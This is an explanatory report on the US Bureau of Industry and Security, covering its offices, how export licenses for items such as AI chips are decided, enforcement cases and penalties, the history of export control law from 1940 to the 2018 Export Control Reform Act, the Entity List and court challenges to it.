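# The Bureau of Industry and Security: its history, structure and legal powers over technology exports

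## What the Bureau does and how it decides on an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the agency of the US Department of Commerce that controls exports of commercial technology. Most of its work concerns dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Examples include machine tools, encryption software, thermal cameras and the chips used to train AI models. The State Department controls most weapons exports, and the Treasury handles financial sanctions. BIS writes the rules for commercial exports, grants or refuses licenses, and investigates companies that ship without a required license.

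The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), as it restates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

These rules also apply outside the United States. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) explains that BIS controls typically follow the item, so a sale between two foreign companies abroad can need an American license. If a German distributor sells a US-made chip to a buyer in Turkey, that is a reexport. If the Turkish buyer then passes the chip to another Turkish firm, that is an in-country transfer. BIS can require a license for either. In a growing number of cases, it also restricts the services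 and support that Americans provide abroad, even when no item subject to the EAR is transferred.

### Offices and people

An under secretary of commerce heads BIS. Jeffrey Kessler, a former partner at the law firm WilmerHale, has held the post since March 2025; the Senate confirmed him by 54 votes to 45, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security*. Under him, two assistant secretaries run the agency's two main halves.

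Export Administration handles rules and licenses. Its offices divide the work by subject, according to the Bureau's *BIS leadership and offices*. One manages national security controls, including those the United States coordinates with other governments through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and dual-use goods. Another covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology. A third studies whether the controls work and whether foreign suppliers offer the same goods. An interagency End-User Review Committee chooses the names for lists of restricted foreign parties, including the best-known one, the Entity List.

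Export Enforcement handles investigations. Its special agents are sworn federal officers who can make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas and seize goods on their way out of the country. A separate office of analysts checks intelligence on foreign buyers for use in license decisions.

BIS also enforces rules on American companies' participation in foreign boycotts, supports the industrial base that supplies the military, and runs a program on the security of information and communications technology.

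David Peters leads Export Enforcement. The Senate voted to confirm him, according to Manufacturing Dive. Export Administration had no confirmed head in mid-November 2026. The Senate Banking Committee had approved one nominee, Landon Heid, by 13 votes to 11 in May 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls* (2025). President Trump later nominated Abby Warren, the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology. She told the same committee on July 23 that she would work to keep the controls "effective and enforceable" (*Opening Statement of Abby Warren*, 2026). But BIS's staff list of November 17 still showed Noah Jaffe "performing the duties of" the assistant secretary, so she had not taken up the post by then. The post of deputy under secretary for policy was also vacant.

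### One chip, step by step

An exporter has to answer a series of questions before shipping anything, and usually does so without contacting BIS. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that developers use to train and run large AI models, is a good example to work through.

**Is the item subject to the EAR?** Anything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, as is anything of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made goods are also subject if they contain more than a set share of controlled US parts or software (usually 25% by value), or if they fall under a foreign direct product rule because US technology, software or equipment was used to make them. The H100 is made in Taiwan but is subject under a foreign direct product rule, while any H100 in a California warehouse is subject simply because it is in the United States.

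**What is its ECCN?** The Commerce Control List (CCL) describes controlled items in technical terms and gives each entry a five-character Export Control Classification Number. The exporter normally does the classifying, though it can ask BIS for a ruling. An H100 falls under 3A090, which breaks down like this:

- **3** is the category, electronics. There are ten, from 0 (nuclear) to 9 (aerospace). Computers are category 4, so a server built around the same chip falls under 4A090.
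- **A** is the product group: physical equipment and components. B stands for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology.
- **0** points to the family of reasons behind the control, here national security. A 1 would mean missile technology, a 2 nuclear proliferation and a 3 chemical or biological weapons.
- **90** is a serial number that separates this entry from its neighbors, such as 3A001.

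Technical thresholds in the entry decide which chips belong there. A weaker processor from the same company can fall outside it.

An item's classification code is only a rough guide to why BIS controls it. The first 0 in 3A090 usually indicates national security, but the formal reasons for that control are "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism". Exporters use the stated reasons, rather than the code, to find the part of the EAR that sets out which destinations need a license.

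Whether an export needs a license depends partly on its destination. For most items, the exporter checks a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, where an X means that a license is required. The EAR also sorts countries into groups, and a country can be in several at once. Group A includes close partners and members of the international control agreements. Group D covers countries of concern, with subgroups for national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3) and missile (D:4) risks, and for US arms embargoes (D:5). Group E covers state sponsors of terrorism and embargoed countries. China is in D:5, and so was Cambodia until February 2026, when BIS removed it but left it in D:1. The State Department had already dropped Cambodia from its own embargo list.

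**Does a license exception apply?** An exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a license, if the shipment meets stated conditions. Strategic Trade Authorization, for example, covers many sensitive items bound for trusted countries. In 2023 BIS created an exception for some AI chips, which requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping to China. It excludes the more powerful chips designed or marketed for data centers, such as the H100.

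**Who is the user, and what is the use?** A shipment that has passed every earlier question can still need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List or an end-use control applies. An end-use control is a license requirement triggered by what the buyer will do with the item. The older ones concern weapons of mass destruction. The newest concerns data centers that rent out computing power, and comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

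Suppose, then, that a California exporter has H100s to sell in December 2026:

- To a Chinese company in Shanghai, it needs a license.
- To that company's subsidiary in Germany, it also needs one, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- To a Malaysian data-center operator, it needs one under the new rule, which added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as destinations with a higher than normal risk of diversion.
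- To a US cloud company's own data center in Malaysia, it does not need one under that provision, as long as the reporting conditions are met.
- To a German company's data center in Frankfurt with German customers, it does not need one.
- To the same Frankfurt data center, if the exporter knows that the operator will rent a significant volume of computing to a Chinese-headquartered company, it needs one again. (The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers.)

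The two Frankfurt cases involve the same chip, country and buyer. Only the buyer's customers differ, and the exporter has to find out about them. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs and not asking.

An ordinary coffee machine matches no entry on the CCL, so it gets the catch-all label EAR99. It is still subject to the EAR, but an exporter can send it to a café in Shanghai without a license. Sending it to Cuba, or to a Chinese university on the Entity List, generally requires one. Exporters could not generally send EAR99 goods to Syria without a license until BIS created a special exception in September 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

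### Four departments, ninety days

When an exporter does need a license, it applies to BIS, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy have the right to review any application under Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must refer it to them, decide it if they have waived review, or return it to the exporter. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection.

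If they agree, that is the end of it. If they disagree, the application climbs:

| Level | Who decides | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce official, after hearing the other departments | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
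| President | The president | 5 days to appeal |

With the 9 and 30 days at the start, the total is 90 days, the order's overall limit for resolving an application or sending it to the president.

Commerce has less power over a license decision once it is appealed. At the first level, the Commerce chair can overrule the other three departments on most items, and they have to appeal if they want to stop the license. At the next level, Commerce has only one vote. Abby Warren was nominated for assistant secretary for Export Administration, a post that matters partly because its holder chairs this second committee.

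A review can also take longer than 90 days, because the count pauses while BIS waits, for example, for the applicant to answer questions or for a check on the buyer abroad. No provision of the order approves an application because it is late, so an exporter whose application is still pending after the limit has no license.

For most kinds of application, the EAR sets a review policy that the departments start from. They normally approve a license under a presumption of approval and refuse it under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review has no presumed outcome. BIS can therefore substantially change how it treats a product without changing the list of items that need a license. Miller & Chevalier report that it did this in January 2026, when it moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that meet security, testing and production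 criteria.

### What happens to companies that get it wrong

ECRA sets the maximum penalties. For a willful violation, a court can fine the violator up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil penalties itself and does not generally have to prove intent. The civil maximum for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. For a company that sells expensive machinery, the transaction value determines the maximum. BIS can also cut a company off from US exports altogether.

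Three recent cases, all of which Miller & Chevalier summarize, turned on quite different mistakes.

*Cadence Design Systems* (July 2025, $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures) concerned what a company knew about its customer. Cadence, a US company, sells the software that engineers use to design chips. One of its Chinese customers, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this. Cadence's lawyers eventually spotted the warning signs and worked to drop the customer, but exports to an associated entity followed. BIS charged those exports under a separate rule against going ahead with a transaction despite knowing of a violation. Cadence admitted to 61 violations and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case.

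*Applied Materials* (February 2026, about $252 million) was about where a product comes from. The company makes equipment for chip factories. After one of its customers was added to the Entity List, it moved the assembly and testing of partly US-built machines to South Korea and shipped them from there without licenses. Its compliance staff reasoned that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. Customs law uses that test to decide a product's country of origin for import purposes, but the test does not appear in the EAR. BIS treated the machines as American and imposed the maximum penalty, twice the value of the transactions, which implies sales of roughly $126 million. The penalty was the second highest in BIS's history. The highest was probably still the $300 million that BIS imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate in April 2023 over its dealings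 with the Chinese company Huawei. The law firm Fenwick described that penalty as the largest up to that time.

*Robert Bosch* (June 2026, about $36 million) concerned German-made sensors and automotive software. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering group produced them with knowledge that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. Major components of the plants were direct products of US technology or software, so a foreign direct product rule from 2020 applied and the items needed US licenses. BIS found that Bosch's small US export compliance team lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the new rule. The Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges, citing Bosch's voluntary disclosure, cooperation and prompt corrective action.

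The three companies supplied design software, factory machinery and car electronics, not AI chips. Two of the cases arose because a company misread or neglected difficult rules on jurisdiction. The penalties are therefore decent evidence that BIS can make large companies take its foreign reach seriously, but much weaker evidence that it can catch smugglers, who use front companies and false paperwork and do not turn themselves in.

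### Staff, money and the complaints about both

BIS does all this with a small staff. In 2024 it had about 587 employees and a budget of $222 million.

Its funding has since fluctuated. In 2025 the administration reportedly withheld $20 million from the agency, and Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* described a growing bipartisan outcry over proposed cuts. But for fiscal 2026 BIS received a $44 million increase for enforcement and technology protection, about a fifth of its 2024 budget, and began hiring agents and overseas officers. For fiscal 2027 it asked for another $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialized engineers. Congress had not approved that request when Miller & Chevalier wrote in mid-2026.

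The new money is mostly for enforcement, while many of the complaints are about licensing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July 2026 that BIS had "reportedly stopped issuing timely export control licenses" and that its activities appeared "to have ground to a halt" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration*, 2026). The licensing claim is secondhand, as "reportedly" indicates. A July 27 letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on the same subject cites press coverage, including a trade-press article about dysfunction and low morale that relied on unnamed sources.

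Still, lawyers who deal with BIS saw much the same thing. Miller & Chevalier found that licensing had slowed on average, that BIS was engaging less with the public, and that it made no additions to or removals from the Entity List in the first half of 2026. The firm attributed the slowdown to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other causes, which is a more charitable explanation than the senator's. In *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Powers (2026) also found that Commerce was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. This is difficult for exporters because the system relies heavily on companies to classify their own goods and vet their own customers.

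Critics have also faulted the Bureau's enforcement. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of failing to enforce its own chip controls. The letter focused on Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting chips to China. Former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). Later in November, a report emerged that BIS agents who enforced the AI chip restrictions had been moved to Lutnick's personal security detail. According to International Business Times' *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (2026), the department confirmed the assignments but called them temporary and cited credible threats against the secretary.

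That reply explains why the agents moved, but not whether BIS could spare them. BIS's recent conduct is a better argument in its favor. It charged Applied Materials the statutory maximum, started hiring agents once it had the money, and asked for enough to double the enforcement team. None of that speeds up licensing, but a bipartisan group of senators has separately proposed a bill to reform how BIS administers licenses. The bill's provisions include new technical advisory committees, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026).

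## From wartime controls to the Export Control Reform Act, 1940 to 2018

The modern system began in July 1940, when Congress authorized the president to restrict exports of military equipment and munitions. Congress extended that power to civilian goods in 1942. The Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to regulate foreign commerce, so the agency now called BIS has always needed a statute to authorize its controls. Until 2018 Congress granted the power for only a few years at a time, and for most of the period after 1994 the grant had expired.

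After the war, Congress kept the controls mainly for economic reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The war had wrecked farms and factories across Europe and East Asia, foreign buyers wanted American goods, and lawmakers worried about inflation at home.

### The Cold War statutes and the allies

The Export Control Act of 1949 turned a wartime measure into a peacetime system. It let the government restrict exports to prevent shortages at home, further foreign policy or protect national security. Congress meant the act to lapse in 1951, but after the Korean War broke out, lawmakers kept renewing it, almost unchanged, for nearly twenty years. In practice, the controls came close to an embargo on the Soviet bloc.

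Because an embargo achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods from another country, the United States and its main European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. It grew to include most of NATO, as well as Japan and Australia. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023) describes CoCom as an informal body that worked largely out of public view because governments feared criticism at home for taking part. Members could block one another's sales. In 1951 Congress added pressure by making American aid conditional on compliance with US export controls.

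By the late 1960s, US companies were complaining that US export controls were stricter than CoCom's and that European and Japanese competitors were winning sales as a result. Congress responded with the Export Administration Act of 1969. The president could still restrict goods that were available from other countries but now had to report the reasons to Congress, and the government had to tell exporters why it refused a license. In 1977 Congress added that US export policy toward a country should no longer depend only on whether its government was communist.

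The Export Administration Act of 1979, from which today's Export Administration Regulations descend, further limited the government's power to restrict exports. Commerce had to check whether foreign suppliers offered a comparable product in sufficient quantity. If they did, it had to lift the national security control unless the president objected. Foreign policy controls expired every year unless the president renewed them and explained them to Congress.

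CoCom lost its purpose with the collapse of the Soviet Union, and its members dissolved it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is much looser. Russia belongs to it, members apply its lists voluntarily, and none can veto another's sale. The United States can therefore control a product that its allies sell freely. American machine tool makers complained of this problem in the Chinese market, and in 2009 BIS's technology office found that buyers in China and Taiwan could already get some of the advanced tools that BIS was controlling.

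### A separate bureau and a new name

For much of the 1980s, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, created in 1980, both promoted and restricted exports. A 1985 law established an under secretary for export administration, and the controls moved to a new Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) on October 1, 1987, according to the International Trade Administration's *Brief History*. The Congressional Research Service instead dates the separation to 1985 and explains that the Reagan administration wanted to keep licensing apart from promotion. The dates probably differ because the law came before the reorganization, and 1987 is the better date for the bureau itself. In 1988, BXA also took over Commerce's work on industrial resources, an early form of BIS's present role in supporting military suppliers.

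An internal departmental order renamed BXA as BIS on April 18, 2002, according to the bureau's *Industry and Security Programs; Change of Agency Name* (2002). In a Commerce Department announcement, Under Secretary Kenneth Juster explained that the bureau's work extended beyond exports to wherever "industry and national security intersect". At the time, the bureau housed an office for protecting critical infrastructure and was the government's main contact with companies on cybersecurity. That work had become prominent after the September 11 attacks seven months earlier.

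Only the bureau's name changed. Its core work was still export licensing and enforcement, and trade promotion stayed with the International Trade Administration. Officials told reporters that the bureau's priorities had not changed, according to Nextgov's *Bureau's new name says security*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* notes in a footnote that the Export Administration Act, including its requirement for the annual report, had expired.

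### Running on emergency powers

Congress put expiry dates in its export control statutes and, from the 1970s on, often failed to renew them in time. When the 1969 act lapsed in 1976, President Ford continued the controls under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War statute. During later lapses, his successors used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate most foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. They cited the lapse of the export control law as that threat.

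| Period | Legal basis of the controls |
| --- | --- |
| 1949–1969 | Export Control Act of 1949 |
| 1969–1979 | Export Administration Act of 1969, with an emergency order during the 1976 lapse |
| 1979–August 1994 | Export Administration Act of 1979, with IEEPA orders during several lapses |
| August 1994–November 2000 | IEEPA (Executive Order 12924) |
| November 2000–August 2001 | Export Administration Act of 1979, temporarily revived |
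| August 2001–August 2018 | IEEPA (Executive Order 13222) |
| Since August 2018 | ECRA |

Congress did try to replace the 1979 act. In September 2001 the Senate passed a new bill by 85 votes to 14, with the Bush administration's support. House committees took up a nearly identical bill but amended it heavily. The administration opposed their changes, and neither bill became law. One obstacle was a proposal to free goods from control once companies sold them in large volumes, which some members feared would release too much sensitive technology.

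Under Executive Order 13222, which President Bush signed on August 17, 2001, Commerce continued to follow the expired act where appropriate. The White House's *Periodic Report on the National Emergency Caused by the Lapse* (2003) calls this "a policy of conforming" to the act's provisions. Most exporters would have noticed little change. BIS reviewed 10,767 license applications in fiscal 2002, six fewer than the year before.

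The weaknesses were mostly legal. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service, in *The Export Administration Act*, listed several:

- Enforcement agents lost their police powers when the act lapsed and had to get themselves deputized as US marshals.
- The 1979 act had shielded most export control decisions from the courts. A president can't take away a court's jurisdiction by executive order, so that shield lapsed too.
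- IEEPA has no explicit provision for keeping license applications confidential. BIS went on withholding them, on the strength of the president's instruction to carry out the expired act as far as the law allowed.
- IEEPA also gave no explicit authority for the rules against joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries.
- Penalties were too low to deter much until Congress raised them in 2007.

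It was also somewhat embarrassing for the United States to urge Russia and China to strengthen their export control laws while its own had expired. The stopgap kept the system running but left BIS open to lawsuits for as long as it lasted. Some of the most important changes to the controls, including the growth of the Entity List, came while BIS had no export control statute in force.

### The Entity List

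The Entity List grew out of a problem with controlling goods by their technical description. A weapons program also needs ordinary pumps, valves and computers, and no list of sensitive items can include them all. In 1991 the government introduced "catch-all" controls, an early kind of end-use control. They required a license for any item if the exporter knew, or BXA had told it, that the item was for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work. Exporters could hardly be expected to know which foreign institutes did such work, so in February 1997 BXA began publishing the institutes' names on the Entity List.

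In August 2008, BIS widened the grounds for listing from weapons proliferation to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. It has since listed companies that helped China build up islands in the South China Sea, police forces involved in repression in Xinjiang, and the telecommunications company Huawei. The list had 1,644 entries in fiscal 2020.

The standard of proof is fairly low. BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organization or person has been or is involved in such activities, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The regulation's examples are only illustrative. Moloney (2025) points out in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that the conduct need not involve American goods.

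A listing imposes a license requirement. For most listed parties, the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items such as coffee machines, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. Some entries cover fewer items or allow case-by-case review for certain goods. In practice, most listed parties face something close to a ban on buying American technology, wherever the seller is.

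A listing is not a financial sanction. It does not freeze a company's bank accounts or stop Americans from buying its products. It also does not prevent a foreign supplier from selling the company goods that fall outside the EAR. That gap matters a great deal for a company that can find non-American suppliers, and it is one reason BIS has taken such an interest in foreign direct product rules.

The End-User Review Committee, which chooses the names on the list, includes Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and in some cases the Treasury. Adding a name takes a majority vote, so three departments are enough. Removing one takes a unanimous vote, so any member department can block it.

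A listed company can ask BIS in writing to remove it, and BIS estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare. BIS doesn't have to give the company much detail about the case against it. Its notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, identify the company and the restrictions but often include little detail on why the committee considers the company a threat. Moloney also criticizes the removal process for long delays and wants BIS to set a more realistic timetable.

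### What Congress enacted in 2018

ECRA became law on August 13, 2018, as part of that year's defense authorization act. It repealed most of the 1979 act, kept the existing EAR in force and, unlike its predecessors, had no expiry date. Casey calls it the first permanent, non-emergency authority for controlling exports. Section numbers below refer to title 50 of the US Code.

In section 4811, Congress set out the purposes of export controls. They include countering weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. They also include preserving US military superiority, strengthening the defense industry, and carrying out foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights". The Congressional Research Service notes that the act was the first export control statute to explicitly treat economic security as part of national security. Congress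 also stated that controls work best when other countries join them, and that the system should be transparent, predictable and timely.

**Items, people and activities (sections 4812 and 4813).** Section 4812 provides for controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. BIS also relies on it to limit the services and support that Americans provide. Earlier rules covered help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and with missiles, and ECRA added help for foreign military intelligence services. Kevin Wolf, a former head of Export Administration, told Congress's commission on China that an American could, for example, need a license to help a Chinese military intelligence agency operate a commercial satellite, even if no controlled goods, software or technology changed hands.

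The controls also apply inside the United States. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff, the EAR treat that as an export to China. The 1979 act did not expressly mention these "deemed exports", but ECRA authorizes controls on them.

Section 4813 directs the secretary of commerce to keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten the United States, to require licenses, and to monitor shipments. Its last clause, which later proved important in court, authorizes any other action necessary to carry out the law, so long as no other law prohibits it.

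Under section 4815 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, Commerce must consider how a proposed export would affect the US defense industry, and must refuse a license that would do it significant harm. Commerce may not charge a fee for an application. The Commerce chair can normally overrule other departments at the first stage of a license dispute. Under section 4822, however, the departments may decide by majority vote when the dispute involves jet engine "hot section" technology, commercial communications satellites, or emerging or foundational technology.

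Section 4817 requires the president to set up an interagency process to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security" and not already covered by other rules. Commerce must then at least require a license to send them to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Edward Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told colleagues that the bill would close gaps through which China could obtain artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors.

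In November 2018 BIS published 14 broad categories of emerging technology for comment, among them AI, microprocessors, robotics and biotechnology. Companies asked it to define any controls narrowly, and it did. By June 2021 the Congressional Research Service could name only a few results of the new process: controls on software that automates the analysis of satellite and other geographic imagery, on certain chambers for growing biological agents and on some precursor chemicals, plus a proposed control on software for DNA synthesis machines. BIS had also adopted 11 controls agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement, on items such as suborbital craft and software for making advanced chips. For foundational technologies, it had only asked the public how to define them.

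That is a small result for almost three years' work on a list that started with AI and microprocessors. The best defense is that Wassenaar controls bind more suppliers than American ones do, and Congress had said it preferred such broader controls. Several members of Congress were unimpressed, partly because the committee that screens foreign investments uses the same list to decide which deals to examine.

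**Procedure and the courts (section 4821).** Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and wait before it takes effect. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court whether the agency had enough evidence and explained itself properly. These requirements come mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 exempts nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from them, except in civil penalty cases, where the accused party can have a formal hearing. The president must notify one committee in each house of Congress before BIS amends the EAR.

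The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still relies on this exemption. In November 2026, it cited section 4821 when it extended, without notice, the suspension of a rule on affiliates of listed companies. It left the comments it had already received for a later rulemaking.

ECRA gave BIS a permanent statute, but it also removed some of the checks in the 1979 act. The president no longer has to renew foreign policy controls each year and justify them to Congress, and the secretary no longer has to testify about them annually.

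### A shirt maker goes to court

The best test so far of the limits on these powers is a lawsuit by Changji Esquel, a textile company that operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. In July 2020 Commerce put Changji on the Entity List, with ten other Chinese companies, for using forced labor. Changji denied the charge and petitioned unsuccessfully for removal. It then sued and asked the court to suspend its listing during the case.

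Its main argument had good support in the text of the statute. Section 4813 requires the secretary to list foreign persons who are threats "pursuant to the policy set forth in section 4811(2)(A)". That paragraph covers weapons, terrorism, military programs and infrastructure, while human rights are covered in 4811(2)(D). The argument was that Congress would have cited that paragraph too if it had wanted Commerce to list companies for human rights abuses.

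The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), relying on the catch-all at the end of section 4813. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, so listing abusers helps to carry out the law, and no provision prohibits it. Commerce must list the threats in the first group and may list others. Changji's lawyers had also conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers, which made it harder to argue that using the existing list was unlawful.

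The standard of review mattered at least as much as the court's reading of the statute. Because section 4821 rules out ordinary review, Changji could argue only that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To win, a company has to show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition; an ordinary misreading of the statute isn't enough. The judges compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in football, and gave Commerce extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy.

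Changji also argued that Commerce had never shown the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. The court doubted that violating a regulation could count as acting ultra vires, and held that even if it could, ultra vires review did not extend to the evidence. So no court examined whether the mill used forced labor. The decision only refused Changji temporary relief, and the appeal did not address its separate due process claim. But the reasoning would apply to almost any company that challenges its listing under ECRA.

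Global Labor Justice-International Labor Rights Forum, in *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker*, welcomed the ruling as the defeat of the first challenge to using the list to protect human rights. The group had filed a brief supporting the government. In March 2023 BIS amended its regulations to state that the list can be used for this purpose.

### How much discretion should BIS have?

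In 2024 the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney expects more challenges to the Entity List as a result, but thinks courts will probably still uphold BIS's broad view of national security. That seems right, especially since the Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA exempts BIS from that act's review provisions. The standard in Changji's case was already more favorable to the government than the one *Loper Bright* abolished.

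The main argument for giving BIS this much freedom is speed. If it had to announce a control months ahead and take comments, foreign buyers could stock up in the meantime. Much of the evidence is secret, and judges have little basis for second-guessing a forecast about another country's weapons program. BIS has also used the power on a small part of trade. In 2019 only 0.4% of US exports by value needed a license, and BIS denied about 1% of the applications for physical goods. (The second figure flatters it somewhat, since exporters rarely apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse.)

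However, a company that BIS lists by mistake has almost no recourse. It may not know the evidence against it, it has to appeal to the same committee that listed it, and a single department can block its removal. Courts will intervene only if BIS has violated an unmistakable prohibition, and ECRA contains few of those. Moloney supports BIS's authority but wants it to give listed parties factual reasons and cite the part of ECRA it is relying on, neither of which would require BIS to warn anyone in advance.

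Litigation over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies shows that closer court review is possible. The drone maker DJI challenged its place on that list, arguing that the Defense Department lacked evidence, had explained its decision poorly and had violated due process. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit reviewed a lower court's full ruling in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, upheld part of it, reversed part and sent the case back. The Pentagon's list has different legal consequences, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the case weakens the claim that national security listings are unsuited to ordinary litigation.

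The need for speed justifies letting BIS issue a control without notice, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the evidence from a judge two years later, when buyers can no longer gain from a warning.

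## How the controls came to be aimed at AI chips, 1990s to January 2025

The bureau was controlling computer exports by speed in the 1990s, long before large AI models existed. It measured speed as composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). National security controls covered computers above 260 MTOPS until 1998, when the limit rose to 2,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The limit for anti-terrorism controls was 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a desktop processor from the 1980s.

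The limits kept rising because ordinary computers kept getting faster. A threshold that covered only weapons laboratories' computers one year could cover office equipment a few years later. In March 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security let exporters send computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to most destinations without a license or advance notice. It also let them send microprocessors of up to 12,000 MTOPS to certain civil users.

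By 2006 the measure no longer worked. It rated a cluster of cheap, mass-market processors as equal to a custom-built vector supercomputer, though the supercomputer was far more useful to weapons designers. It also counted operations on short numbers, which manufacturers had added to cheap processors for multimedia. Counting them could make a machine look twice as powerful for scientific work as it was.

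BIS and its Wassenaar partners switched to adjusted peak performance, which is a machine's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for a vector machine or 0.3 for any other. The new limit was 0.75, which a vector supercomputer reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. BIS chose that limit partly because China already had commodity clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise this limit too, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

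The 2006 formula left out the short operations that matter most for AI. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so developers train them largely with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and a chip can be excellent at that while being unremarkable at 64-bit physics calculations. Leaving out short operations made sense when the main worry was nuclear simulation, but it meant that BIS had no good way to measure AI chips until 2022.

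### From machines to buyers

While the speed limits were loosening, BIS began to restrict computer exports by customer. In February 2015 it added four Chinese organizations to the Entity List over supercomputers that it believed had a role in nuclear weapons work. One was the National University of Defense Technology, which Cadence later supplied under an alias. Limits on the speed of complete machines did little to restrict the university because it could build its own, as it had done with TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, using American processors and boards.

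BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List on May 16, 2019, and added 46 more affiliates that August. The Congressional Research Service describes the listing as part of a wider effort to keep Huawei's equipment out of the world's 5G networks. In October 2019 BIS listed eight Chinese technology companies, along with police bodies in Xinjiang, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The companies included the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech recognition company iFlytek.

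BIS was also losing confidence in the distinction between civilian and military buyers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, which makes a promise of civilian use much less reliable. In April 2020, BIS's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* abolished the exception that had included the 12,000 MTOPS limit.

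### Why a chip made in Taiwan can need an American license

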